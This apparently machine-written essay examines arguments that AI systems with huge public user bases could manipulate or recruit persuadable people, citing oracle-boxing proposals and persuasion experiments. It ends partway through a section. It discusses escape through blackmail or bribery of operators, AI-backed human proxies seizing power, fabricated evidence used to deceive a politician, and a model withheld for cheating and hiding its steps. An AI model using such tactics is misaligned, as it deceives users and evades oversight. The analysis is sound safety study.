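# Weakest-link and distributed-recruitment arguments about manipulation by widely used AI systems

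## Oracle AI, vetted operators and today's public chatbots

The weakest-link and distributed-recruitment arguments about manipulation come from AI safety research. Both start from a change in who talks to AI. Early proposals assumed that a few vetted people would put questions to a powerful system, but more than a billion unscreened people now talk to AI systems every week.

According to the weakest-link argument, some of a system's many users will be persuadable enough to help it achieve its goal. A few would be enough, so other users' good judgement offers little protection. According to the distributed-recruitment argument, a system could divide a goal into innocuous tasks and have many people carry them out without knowing the goal. It would then never need to persuade anyone to do something they would recognise as wrong.

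Both arguments apply only if an AI system pursues some aim its users would refuse to serve, and they concern how much a huge public adds to the danger. Developers do find models carrying out tasks in ways nobody approved. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, dropped the launch of a model named GPT-6.1 Astra because it strayed too often from its instructions, tended to cheat and did not always disclose the steps it took, according to TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* (2026). This is far from a plan to manipulate the public. Whether any current system has such a plan is a separate question from whether a public of this size would help one succeed.

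### The oracle and its operators

An oracle AI is a proposed AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe a system in a "box" that can affect the outside world only through a single output channel. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Stuart Armstrong imagines physical containment in a cage full of inert gas, ringed with high explosives and buried in a concrete bunker, with someone standing by to set off the charges.

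Part of Armstrong's case for confining an oracle AI to a box is that this closes off the physical routes of escape, above all any access to manufacturing. An oracle is also easier to agree about. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want to build different values into an AI that acts freely, but they would all want an oracle to stay in its box and answer accurately.

The box cannot close the channel through which an oracle AI's answers come, because the oracle is useless if nobody reads them. Anyone who reads them can act in the outside world, contact other people and perhaps release the oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke list feigned benevolence, blackmail and bribery among the ways an oracle might win more control, along with answers whose side effects eventually lead to its release. So a great deal depends on the operator, a person chosen and trained to question the oracle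 and read its answers. Each additional reader is another possible way out, so the design naturally leads to a small team under the developer's control. Armstrong writes of picking "the least corruptible gatekeeper we can find", but does not think that this would be enough on its own.

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) treats the human element as the weakest point. Engineers know roughly what a wall will withstand, but much less about what a person will. The paper considers anyone vulnerable to social engineering, which means getting what one wants by manipulating people instead of breaking machines. Armstrong's companion paper argues that a sufficiently capable oracle could guess each individual's weaknesses and fit its arguments to them. Good character would be no defence, because the oracle could offer a decent person an end to poverty or disease. In informal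 role-play exercises that Armstrong cites, three of five people playing the gatekeeper gave in to another person playing the AI.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom would therefore forbid long, undirected conversations with the oracle. They want operators to ask narrow questions and independent experts to check the output. A short exchange gives the oracle little time to learn what moves a particular operator or to build trust. The answer to a narrow question can be tested, and an expert who took no part in the conversation can assess it without having been swayed by the earlier exchange.

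The companion paper adds a few more precautions. Developers could reset the oracle after each run, which would prevent some kinds of long-term planning. They could limit its answers, even to just yes or no. They could also restrict what they tell it, though Armstrong expects less from this, since a very intelligent system might infer a great deal from any question. And they could check a random sample of answers, chosen only after the oracle has given them. If the developers ask only questions they could eventually solve themselves, exhaustively testing a thousand answers would give them a good estimate of how far to trust the rest.

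None of this rested on measurement. Armstrong and O'Rourke say it is unclear how easy it is to manipulate humans by giving them answers, so they assume the worst case, an arbitrarily intelligent oracle with at least one possible output that would lead to its release. This is a reasonable way to design a safe system, because a design that survives the hardest case will survive easier ones. But it doesn't help estimate how likely an actual person is to give way to an actual chatbot. Similarly, it is useful for a guard to assume that anyone can be socially engineered, but evidence is needed to show that this is true.

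### The precautions beside present practice

Armstrong and his colleagues wrote these rules for a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than the people controlling it, and no company ever promised to run a public chatbot by them. Still, both arguments start from the difference between these rules and how public chatbots are run today.

ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users by OpenAI's count, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026). The Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in August, according to Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026), and Meta had already reported more than a billion monthly users for its Meta AI assistant in the autumn of 2025. These figures should not be added together because, as TVN24 points out, OpenAI counts by the week and its rivals by the month, and many people presumably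 use more than one of the three. The figures also come from the companies themselves, which may count a person with two accounts twice. But even if a sixth of ChatGPT's total were duplicates, it would still have a billion weekly users.

Nobody interviews these users, tests how well they resist pressure or trains them to notice it, and it is hard to see how anybody could. In *OpenAI: ChatGPT Search Is About 20% of Google's* (2026), ChatGPT's consumer product lead, Adam Fry, told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that it had grown from 1 billion to 1.2 billion weekly users in 60 days, a net gain of more than three million people a day. The developer chooses an operator in the 2012 sense, but chatbot users choose the chatbot themselves, perhaps when they are upset, and the developer knows little about them beforehand.

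Today's public chatbots also lack the ban on long, undirected conversations. In August 2026 OpenAI lifted the message limits on ordinary text chat for free users, according to Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6* (2026), so a conversation can run as long as the user wants. People don't keep to narrow questions either. Fry told Kantrowitz that early users mostly wanted help with writing and code, but have since moved on to many other topics, including money and health. Armstrong's oracle could communicate only by text, whereas 250 million people a week now speak or dictate to ChatGPT, and 63% of Gemini's users talk to it aloud.

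Companies test their models before release, but no independent expert reads a particular answer before the user does. The conversation is private, and users often ask about things they cannot easily check, perhaps because they cannot check them.

Giving an AI system memory goes against the advice to reset it after each run. The clearest cases are personal agents, which carry out tasks for a user instead of only replying. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, draw on a person's earlier ChatGPT conversations to remember preferences, as dpa-AFX reports. Meta's agent, Muse, goes further by automatically compiling a page on each person in the user's life, including partners, friends and colleagues, with the history of the relationship and dates such as birthdays. Wired reported this from internal instructions that a researcher had extracted, according to Infobae's *Cuál es la diferencia entre los asistentes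 ChatGPT, IA Dots de OpenAI* (2026). Some of the people on those pages have never used Muse. Armstrong worried about what an oracle might infer from the wording of a question. A personal agent has much less need to infer, because users give it their calendars and email so that it can be useful.

Agents also fall outside the definition of an oracle, because they act as well as answer questions. Dots can browse, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. They can also act unprompted. *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) says they "find ways to help before you ask". *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI opened Dots on December 2 to subscribers paying $20 a month. Access on an individual plan had previously cost at least $100. Muse has a free tier. Agents still reach far fewer people than chatbots do.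 OpenAI offers Dots only on paid plans, and it has a little over 100 million paying subscribers, about one in twelve of its weekly users.

Muse asks permission before sensitive actions such as sending an email or buying something, and OpenAI uses permissions and custom rules to restrict what Dots may do, as described in Engadget's *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (2026). Users can also watch a Dot's tasks and stop them. These checks protect against an agent's mistakes, but they are weaker against manipulation because the person who gives permission is the same unscreened user the agent has been talking to, and not the separate observer that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom wanted.

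### Persuasion, manipulation and the average effect

Testing either argument requires evidence of how much AI systems influence people and clear definitions of persuasion and manipulation. Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether by fair or unfair means. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or exploiting a weakness instead of giving them reasons they can inspect. A chatbot that gets a smoker to quit by presenting accurate figures on lung cancer has persuaded them without manipulation. If it invents a test result instead, it has manipulated them, even though the outcome is just as good. An experiment that measures only how much people's beliefs or behavior changed would not show which method the chatbot used.

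The usual tool is a randomized experiment. Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot can raise support for a new tax. They recruit 2,000 people and randomly assign 1,000 to talk to a chatbot instructed to argue for the tax. The other 1,000, the control group, talk to the same chatbot for about as long, but on an unrelated subject. Afterwards everyone rates their support for the tax from 0 to 100. The average effect is the difference in mean outcome between people assigned to the persuasive conversation and people assigned to the control conversation. If the mean ratings are 58 and 50, the average effect is 8 percentage points (pp). A percentage point is a difference of one on a 0–100 scale or between two percentages, so the same arithmetic works for actions. If 12% of the persuasion group and 9% of the control group sign a petition, the average effect is 3 pp.

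Because participants are assigned at random, the researchers can attribute the difference to the conversation. People who already liked the tax are equally likely to land in either group, as are people who are stubborn or bored. The control conversation accounts for the effect of taking part in a study and chatting to a machine for ten minutes. Chance can still produce a small gap. If individual ratings have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 25 points, the gap between two groups of 1,000 will typically vary by about 1 point through chance, so a gap of 8 points is far too large to be luck.

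The persuasive conversation's effect on a given person is the difference between the rating they would give after it and the rating they would give after the control conversation. Nobody can observe this effect, because each person has only one of the two conversations. The experiment instead estimates the average effect across people by comparing the mean ratings after each conversation. This limits what it can show about the weakest-link argument, which concerns a few individuals whose effects are far from the average.

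## The argument that a billion users must include someone persuadable

A version of the weakest-link argument is much older than public chatbots.

### From one human on the internet to a billion users

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter drafted for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008), Yudkowsky (2006) imagines an AI that has become far more intelligent than people but has no body, only an internet connection. The AI works out how to make something that would give it power over the physical world and orders the ingredients online from commercial suppliers. It then needs "at least one human connected to the Internet" whom it can pay, blackmail or fool into receiving the ingredients and combining them as instructed.

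Yudkowsky offers this plan as an illustration and expects a cleverer mind would find a better one. In the chapter, he assumes the AI has unlimited power as an engineering precaution, because an AI that would hurt people if it had magical abilities is badly designed whether or not it has them. Armstrong and O'Rourke later assumed the worst case for much the same reason. So the passage is not an estimate of how many suitable people exist or how hard they would be to find.

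The person in the scenario may not be unusual. Plenty of people would accept a parcel and follow some instructions for money if they had no idea what the result was for, and the more innocent the request looked, the more people would agree. Anyone who did so would be an unwitting helper, so the passage also contains the basis of the distributed-recruitment argument.

An AI could also recruit more people if it paid or threatened them. One view in the discussion of *my brush with superhuman persuasion*, a LessWrong forum post, is that bribery and blackmail are the most effective forms of persuasion, and that an AI could learn enough about each person's secrets, fears and desires to use them well. Bribery is a poor way to move a whole population because each bribe costs money, but the expense hardly matters if a plan needs only one person.

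*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an online essay, argues that an AI seeking power could pick a human "proxy" from among chatbot users, or more realistically a portfolio of proxies, and help them take over a country. As evidence that such people exist, the essay points to "AI psychosis", an informal name for delusions that develop or deepen during long conversations with a chatbot. Some of the people affected have damaged their own lives by acting out of character. The author thinks it absurd to suppose that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, would struggle to find willing helpers among chatbot users.

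The author concedes that the people affected so far are probably more mentally ill than average, but expects smarter models to affect more ordinary people too. The essay doesn't estimate how many. It still adds to the older scenario, because Yudkowsky's AI had to look for its helper, whereas chatbot users start the conversation themselves and often explain what is troubling them.

### The premises

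Written out, the argument runs like this:

1. People differ in persuadability, and at least a few would do what the system wants if it tried to persuade them.
2. Nobody screens the public, so some of these people are among the system's users.
3. The system can reach them and recognise them.
4. One or a few of them are enough.
5. Nobody stops them.
6. Therefore, the system gets what it wants.

The conclusion follows if all five premises are true. Having more users makes it more likely that some are persuadable, but it also gives the system more people to sort through, and it doesn't affect whether one person can achieve the goal.

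Differences between people don't guarantee that one of a billion users can be persuaded. People differ in height, but no crowd is large enough to contain someone four metres tall. The argument holds only if some user would do the particular thing the system asks, and persuadability depends on the request as well as the person. Someone who would send their savings to an imaginary lover might refuse at once to hurt a stranger. So there is no single group of persuadable people whom a system could use for any purpose.

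### The chance of at least one

Suppose that a share *p* of the population would do a particular thing if a particular system tried to persuade them. The chance that a randomly chosen person would not is 1 − *p*. The chance that none of *N* people would is (1 − *p*)^*N*, if they are chosen independently. So the chance that the group contains at least one persuadable person is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

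If *p* is one in a million, a group of ten operators has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of including such a person. A billion users would include about 1,000 of them, and the chance of including none is less than 1 in 10<sup>400</sup>.

| Share who are persuadable | Ten operators | A million users | A billion users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.001% | 63% | almost 100% |
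| 1 in a billion | 0.000001% | 0.1% | 63% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.000000001% | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

If about 1 person in 15 were persuadable, a group of ten operators would have an even chance of including someone persuadable. A group of a billion users would have the same chance if only 1 person in 1.4 billion were persuadable. These figures assume that the developer picks the ten operators at random, so the difference comes entirely from the size of the groups. Careful vetting would make the operators even safer, but a small group would have most of its advantage without it.

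The formula does not show, though, that a billion users must include someone persuadable. If *p* is zero, the probability is zero however many users there are, and nobody knows what *p* is for any request that matters. Suppose it is equally likely that nobody would do what is asked and that two people in a million would. The average is still one in a million, and the risk from ten operators is still about 1 in 100,000. But the chance that a billion users include at least one persuadable person drops from near certainty to 50%. Adding users cannot raise it further, because the remaining doubt is about whether any human being would do it.

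The same *p* can also describe two different populations. One person in a million might be certain to comply, or everyone might have a one-in-a-million chance of complying when asked. Either way, a system that tried to persuade all billion users could expect about 1,000 successes. In the first case, a system that could recognise the 1,000 people who would comply would need to approach only them. In the second, no user is more likely to comply than any other, so the system would have to approach all billion to expect the same number of successes, and almost all of them would refuse.

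### How extreme the most persuadable user would be

Another way to see the effect of numbers is to ask how susceptible the most susceptible user would be. Suppose that susceptibility follows a normal distribution, the bell curve on which about two thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the mean. Among ten people picked at random, the most susceptible would on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for this expected maximum in a group of *n* people, where ln is the natural logarithm:

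(0.2069 ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)^4

They state it for groups of up to 100 million, for which it gives 5.7. Extended to a billion, it gives about 6.1.

The top score rises with group size because a larger group is more likely to include a rarer person. In a group of *N* people, it usually lies near the level that only one person in *N* exceeds. The normal curve falls so steeply that this level rises very slowly. Going from ten people to a billion makes the group 100 million times larger but raises the top score only from 1.5 to about 6 standard deviations above the mean. ChatGPT's recent growth from 1 billion to 1.2 billion weekly users would have added about 0.03.

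Now suppose that a person complies with a request if their susceptibility is above some threshold, which is higher for requests that people find harder to accept. The number of people above it changes very quickly:

| Threshold (standard deviations above the mean) | Share of people above it | Expected number in a billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 32,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 290 |
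| 6 | 1 in a billion | 1 |
| 7 | 1 in 780 billion | 0.001 |

So a billion users might include hundreds of people who would agree to one request and nobody who would agree to a slightly worse one. The system's skill matters just as much. If a more persuasive model lowered the threshold from 6 to 5, it would find 290 times as many people, the same gain as increasing the number of users to 290 billion. This could justify the word "slightly" in the title of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*. A commenter on the essay doubts that even slightly superhuman persuasion will come soon, arguing that evolution has optimised human minds heavily for persuasion and hardly at all for mathematics, but then wavers because language models already write good oral arguments for the US Supreme Court.

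All of this depends on the normal curve. Some quantities, such as wealth, have heavy tails, so extreme values are much more common than they would be on a normal curve. For example, if the share of people above a level *x* is 1/*x*³, with a minimum level of 1, doubling the level always cuts the share above it to an eighth. The level that one person in a billion exceeds is then 1,000, which is about 1,150 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 6 on the normal curve.

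If susceptibility means the chance that someone complies, it can't literally behave like this, because a probability can't exceed 1. A heavy tail would instead mean that many more people lie above the high thresholds, and that raising the threshold excludes fewer of them. Experiments would be needed to show how people actually differ. Studying a handful of operators wouldn't reveal which kind of tail there is, because in the heavy-tailed example the level that one person in ten exceeds is only about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, lower than on the normal curve.

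### Goals that one person can achieve

The term "weakest link" implies a rule for how people's resistance combines. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, examines such rules for public goods, which benefit everyone in a community whether or not they contributed. Economists had traditionally added up the contributions, as in a charity collection. Hirshleifer points out that the community sometimes gets only the smallest contribution. If each household on a low island builds its own stretch of sea wall, the lowest stretch determines whether the island floods. Hirshleifer (1985), in a short correction, writes this weakest-link rule as *X* = min *xᵢ*, where *xᵢ* is person *i*'s contribution. Under the best-shot rule, the community gets the largest contribution. If several laboratories are looking for a vaccine, the one that finds the best vaccine supplies everybody.

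The same rules apply if each person's contribution is their resistance to a system's persuasion. Which rule is right depends on the goal.

| What the system wants | Who has to go along | What protects everyone else |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A secret that many people know | Any one of them | The resistance of the least resistant person (weakest-link) |
| A particular referendum result | Enough voters to change the result | The resistance of all the voters together (summation) |
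| An action that two officials must approve | Both of them | The resistance of the more resistant official (best-shot) |

The weakest-link argument works for the secret, provided that the people who know it use the chatbot, but it fails for the referendum. Suppose that 50 million people vote. If one in a million is exceptionally persuadable, that makes 50 votes. If a system shifted the average voter's chance of supporting one side by one percentage point, that side would gain 500,000 votes. We should therefore worry much more about a campaign's average effect on voters than about its effect on the most persuadable ones.

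When two officials must both approve an action, either can stop it by refusing. If each independently has a one in a thousand chance of giving in, the chance that both do is one in a million. Organisations ask for second signatures partly for this reason. A second signature turns a weakest-link problem into a best-shot one, as long as the second official doesn't defer to the first or take advice from the same system.

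Large plans usually mix these structures. Yudkowsky's AI needs only one person to do one job, which is an almost pure weakest-link case. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* uses the examples of Hitler, Lenin and Bonaparte, who each needed soldiers, officials and many supporters to take power. An AI might have to persuade only the leader, but the leader would then have to persuade everyone else, and the resistance of large numbers of people would matter again.

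The author sees this difficulty and asks whether an AI could start by persuading the head of an AI company instead of a crowd. Programmers almost everywhere use these companies' models to write code, so a company under an AI's influence could ship spyware to nearly anyone and also reach its own chatbot's users. In that case, one person might almost be enough. But company heads rarely write or release software themselves, and any of the staff who did it for them might refuse or tell someone.

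### Persuadable people in the right place

Many harmful goals require someone with a particular password, laboratory, rank or set of skills. The head of an AI company, for example, is useful to an AI because of the job. A user who is easy to persuade but lacks what the goal requires is no use for it.

Suppose that one user in a million is persuadable and that, independently, one in a million holds the needed position. The chance that a given user meets both conditions is one in a trillion. Among a billion users, the expected number of matches is 0.001. About 1,000 users would be persuadable, but almost certainly none of them would hold the needed position.

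This calculation depends on the number of users who hold the position, multiplied by the chance that each of them is persuadable. In the example, 1,000 users hold it, and adding another billion who don't would make no difference. Nearly every user counts if the task needs only someone with a postal address, but if only a few dozen people in the world could do it, at most a few dozen users count, however popular the chatbot is.

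This also changes the comparison with an oracle's operators. There might be only ten operators, but all of them are already well placed. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of being persuadable, the expected number of matches is 0.00001. The billion users in the example produce only 100 times as many matches, even though they outnumber the operators by 100 million to one.

The result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If people in the needed position are ten times as likely as others to be persuadable, the expected number of matches rises to 0.01. If they are 1,000 times as likely, it rises to 1. If the persuadable people are exactly the people who hold the position, there are 1,000 matches, and if nobody who holds the position is persuadable, there are none.

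The true value within this range is hard to know. For two traits this rare, a correlation coefficient of only 0.001 raises the expected number of matches from 0.001 to 1. An ordinary survey would not detect a correlation that small, yet it would mean that one in a thousand people in the position is persuadable, compared with one in a million people generally. Anyone who claims such a correlation should be able to explain why people in the position would be so much more persuadable.

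*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that the heads of AI companies would be much easier than most people for an AI to win over. They tend to get the job because they expect AI to turn out well, and like anyone they favour what they helped create. A commenter on the essay suggests the opposite about security experts and engineers, who the commenter thinks would be the most practical recruits. Young professionals of this kind seem to the commenter surprisingly resistant to becoming attached to an AI. Most of the people the commenter had seen declare love for a chatbot were older, and about four fifths were women. Both claims are impressions, and both may be right, since people in one useful position could be easier to persuade than average even if people in another are harder. Employers also vet people for some sensitive jobs, which should make persuadable people rarer in them.

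A system might also create the match by finding someone persuadable and helping them into the position, with advice on what to study, which job to apply for and how to impress the people in charge. This is roughly the portfolio of proxies proposed in the essay. Independence then matters less, because the system starts with 1,000 persuadable people and needs only one of them to rise far enough. But a career takes years, and the system would have to keep its influence over each person throughout.

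### Whether society would adapt

The essay grew out of a disagreement with a friend, who thinks there is "mostly an efficient market for power", meaning that if there were an easy way to gain power over people, somebody would already have used it and others would have learned to guard against it. The friend contrasts people with a computer running FreeBSD, which can be fine one minute and under an intruder's control the next. People, in the friend's view, notice when something odd is going on and can start to resist before they understand it.

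The author replies that some people have seized whole countries anyway, and an AI could help someone do it again. Lenin and Bonaparte were lucky to live in unsettled times, but the author thinks luck was only part of their success. Lenin failed for years before war created an opportunity, and an AI could wait too. It could also help destabilise a society or exploit unemployment that AI itself may cause. The author accepts that most people with such ambitions fail, so the AI would support several proxies and then concentrate on those making progress.

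History shows that resistance can fail, but it is much weaker evidence of how often, because the ambitious people who did not succeed are mostly forgotten. The portfolio is meant to make up for a low success rate, and the at-least-one formula applies here too. If each proxy has a 1% chance of success, 100 proxies give a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. But this again assumes independence, which the friend disputes. Once people discover one politician taking orders from a chatbot, they will look for others, and the remaining 99 will be less likely to succeed.

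So the objection works well against slow, public plans that involve many people. It has less force against a single request in a private conversation, where society may have nothing to react to until the damage is done. Reacting afterwards would still help, because a developer that learned of one such case could change the model for all its users at once, and the same method might not work again. That depends on someone detecting the case.

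### Relying on good advice

In the weakest-link argument, the system looks for people who are unusually easy to persuade. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay from early 2026, describes a danger that doesn't depend on finding such people. The essay is about AIs that have aims their developers did not intend and that would outperform humans at every job that can be done remotely. It argues that believing what a very capable AI says will usually be in people's own interest, and that it is therefore a mistake to picture persuasion as a salesman talking someone round.

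The essay's example is a busy politician who once ignored the AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill, after which emergency repairs cost the state $40 million. Later the AI falsely claims that a longtime adviser is secretly working against the politician. Several things seem to support the claim. The chief of staff has noticed that the adviser is often away. The AI has fabricated a think tank report concluding that the adviser's foreign policy suggestions have been consistently misguided. The politician also receives angry emails from constituents, and some of these emails are real. When the politician asks for evidence against the claim, the AI supplies the weakest it can find.

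The politician isn't being foolish. If 99 out of 100 of the AI's surprising claims have been true, few people could do better by checking each claim themselves than by believing them all. But an AI with its own aims could choose which claim to make false. This is still manipulation, because it works by deceiving the politician, but it exploits people's lack of time to check everything. The author also argues that people who refuse to trust such an AI will work more slowly and lose out to those who trust it.

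If this is right, perhaps one in ten of the 1,000 users in the needed position would act on a false claim from an adviser with an excellent record. That would be 100 people instead of 0.001. One in ten is only an illustration, but each person's chance of acting on the claim no longer has to be tiny, because the manipulation doesn't depend on a rare trait. The system also wouldn't need a billion users. One that only government ministers used could be just as dangerous, and more so if they relied on it heavily.

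One objection is that others, starting with the adviser, would expose the lie. The author doubts that this would be enough, pointing to how long tobacco executives maintained that smoking was safe. An AI that summarises the politician's reading could also leave out the correction or present it unfairly. A competing AI might expose the lie, but only if it had some reason to and the politician could hear it.

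This view also has limits. The author expects such AIs to get most people to do "slightly crazy" things, such as distrusting a loyal adviser, but doubts that they could convince anyone that 1 + 1 = 3. Human advisers already have their own agendas and often exaggerate the threats in their own field, yet governments survive them, partly because politicians hear from several people who disagree and then make up their own minds. That protection would weaken if the politician, the staff and the think tanks all relied on the same AI, because seemingly separate sources could all trace back to it.

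The two views also have different implications for vetting. A developer can reduce the danger from a rare susceptibility by choosing operators who lack it. But if the danger is reliance on an adviser that has earned trust, a careful and intelligent operator may be as exposed as anyone, because relying on a good adviser is usually sensible. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom wanted independent experts to check an oracle's output, which would still help as long as the experts did not consult the oracle themselves.

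## How far one conversation moves opinions and actions on average

Nobody has measured what share of people would help an AI do something harmful, so the weakest-link argument has no measured figure for *p*. Researchers have studied easier questions, such as how far a single conversation moves people's political opinions on average and whether it gets them to sign petitions or give small sums to charity. In these experiments, the best AI systems now persuade better than trained humans. But most of the effect on opinions fades within months, and few people have such conversations unless someone pays them to.

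### Opinions straight after a conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, with 76,977 responses from more than 42,000 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with statements about one of 707 political issues on a scale from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular stance on that issue, and then rated the statements again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

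Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points on average, and models told to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, compares a shift of about ten points to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and walking out lukewarm about it. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion 41% more than a 200-word message from the same model, and for the larger GPT-4.5 a conversation moved it 52% more.

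The researchers also changed how they built and instructed the models, to see what made them more persuasive:

| Change | Extra effect (pp) |
| --- | --- |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| An instruction to supply facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Picking the most promising of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Picking the most promising of at least 12 draft replies (commercial models) | 0.6 |
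| Information about the user | 0.4 |

The researchers trained a second model on earlier conversations to predict how much each draft reply would change someone's mind, then used it to choose between drafts. This raised the effect of one small open model from about 6 to 9 percentage points, matching that of a much larger commercial model. A developer's ordinary training choices can matter as much. Two versions of GPT-4o, similar in size and dated less than eight months apart, differed in their effect by 3.5 percentage points.

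Information about the user helped surprisingly little, given Armstrong's fear that an oracle would fit its arguments to each person's weaknesses. The models received the participant's starting opinion, the reasons they gave for it and, in some versions, nine facts such as age and party. No version increased the shift in opinion by more than 1 percentage point. But facts like these reveal little about a person's weaknesses, and a personal agent that reads someone's email has far more information about them.

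Hause Lin and colleagues, in a *Nature* paper, tested whether chatbots could also change people's views of election candidates. Before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, they randomly assigned participants to a chatbot promoting one side or the other. According to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), more than 2,300 Americans took part two months before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the shifts reached 10 points. About one in ten Canadian and Polish participants changed who they said they would vote for, compared with one in 25 Americans, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence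 voters* (2025). David Rand, a senior author, cautioned that intending to vote for someone is not the same as voting for them.

AIhub puts the 3.9-point shift at about four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested during the 2016 and 2020 elections, but those tests involved different people in different years. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* by randomly assigning people to a chatbot, a video of a human advocate or an unrelated video. Across 10,417 people in two experiments, the chatbots were no more persuasive than the videos of human advocates.

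*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), a study of 12,988 people in August 2025, found that newer models were more persuasive than campaign videos. On whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that states charge their own residents, a video raised the share of people in favour by 13.5 percentage points (pp), and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 pp. Some of the difference may come from the extra time people spent with the chatbots, which typically wrote more than 600 words, while the video lasted a minute at most. Instructing models to supply facts was also less reliable than it had seemed. It made some models slightly more persuasive, but cut the effect of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 17.1 to 12.7 pp.

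A 20 pp rise in the share of people who support a policy can't be compared directly with a 10-point rise in its average rating, because the change in support depends heavily on how many people start near the middle of the scale. Suppose a rating above 50 on a 100-point scale counts as support. If everyone moves from 45 to 55, the average rises by 10 points and support goes from 0% to 100%. If everyone moves from 20 to 30, the average rises by the same amount but support stays at 0%.

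### AI against expert persuaders

A campaign video can't answer back, so beating one may not mean much. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, set AI against people who persuade for a living or for sport. They ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations, all by text. Nobody told participants whether their partner was a human or an AI, and the control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral subject. In the first two experiments, AI moved attitudes by an average of 13.9 pp against this control. A pooled analysis of the three experiments on attitudes, in which AI's effect was about 13 pp, gives these results for the humans:

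| Human persuaders | Effect against control (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, voted on which issues to argue, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their effect rose to 9.7 pp, which was not clearly better than before and still 4.1 pp below the AI's.

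AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words, and the advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length. An AI conversation contained about 37 checkable claims, and conditions with more claims produced larger effects. Whether the claims were true made little difference, and participants who heard more false claims were barely more likely to suspect that their partner had made things up. Some of this persuasion therefore worked by misleading people, but the 13.9 pp figure includes both misleading persuasion and persuasion with accurate evidence.

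### How long the effect lasts

In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Free Malaysia Today reports that about a third of the effect remained after a month in the US election experiment. When Chen and colleagues surveyed their first group again after five weeks, 57% of the chatbot's effect on an average of three immigration questions remained, but its effect on the question about college fees alone had fallen from about 13 percentage points to 5.

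The longest follow-up comes from the experiments with expert persuaders. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants to rate the same issues again, and 2,782 did so, a median of ten months after the conversation. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 3.3 pp. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers had not planned this follow-up when they registered the experiments, but because some of AI's effect lasted ten months, it is less likely that participants had only been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

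How much this decay would hinder an AI depends on how long people must stay persuaded. Someone who agrees to post a parcel this afternoon only has to stay convinced until it is posted, but a single conversation would not be enough to keep a political proxy loyal for years. Regular conversations might renew the effect or even add to it, but none of these follow-ups tested that.

### From opinions to actions

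An AI that needs a human helper needs that person to act, and people often don't act on their opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, therefore measured actions. They recruited 14,779 UK adults and told AI models to persuade them to sign one of eight real petitions, about subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The control group talked to an AI about a neutral topic. To count as having signed, a participant had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation and click to sign.

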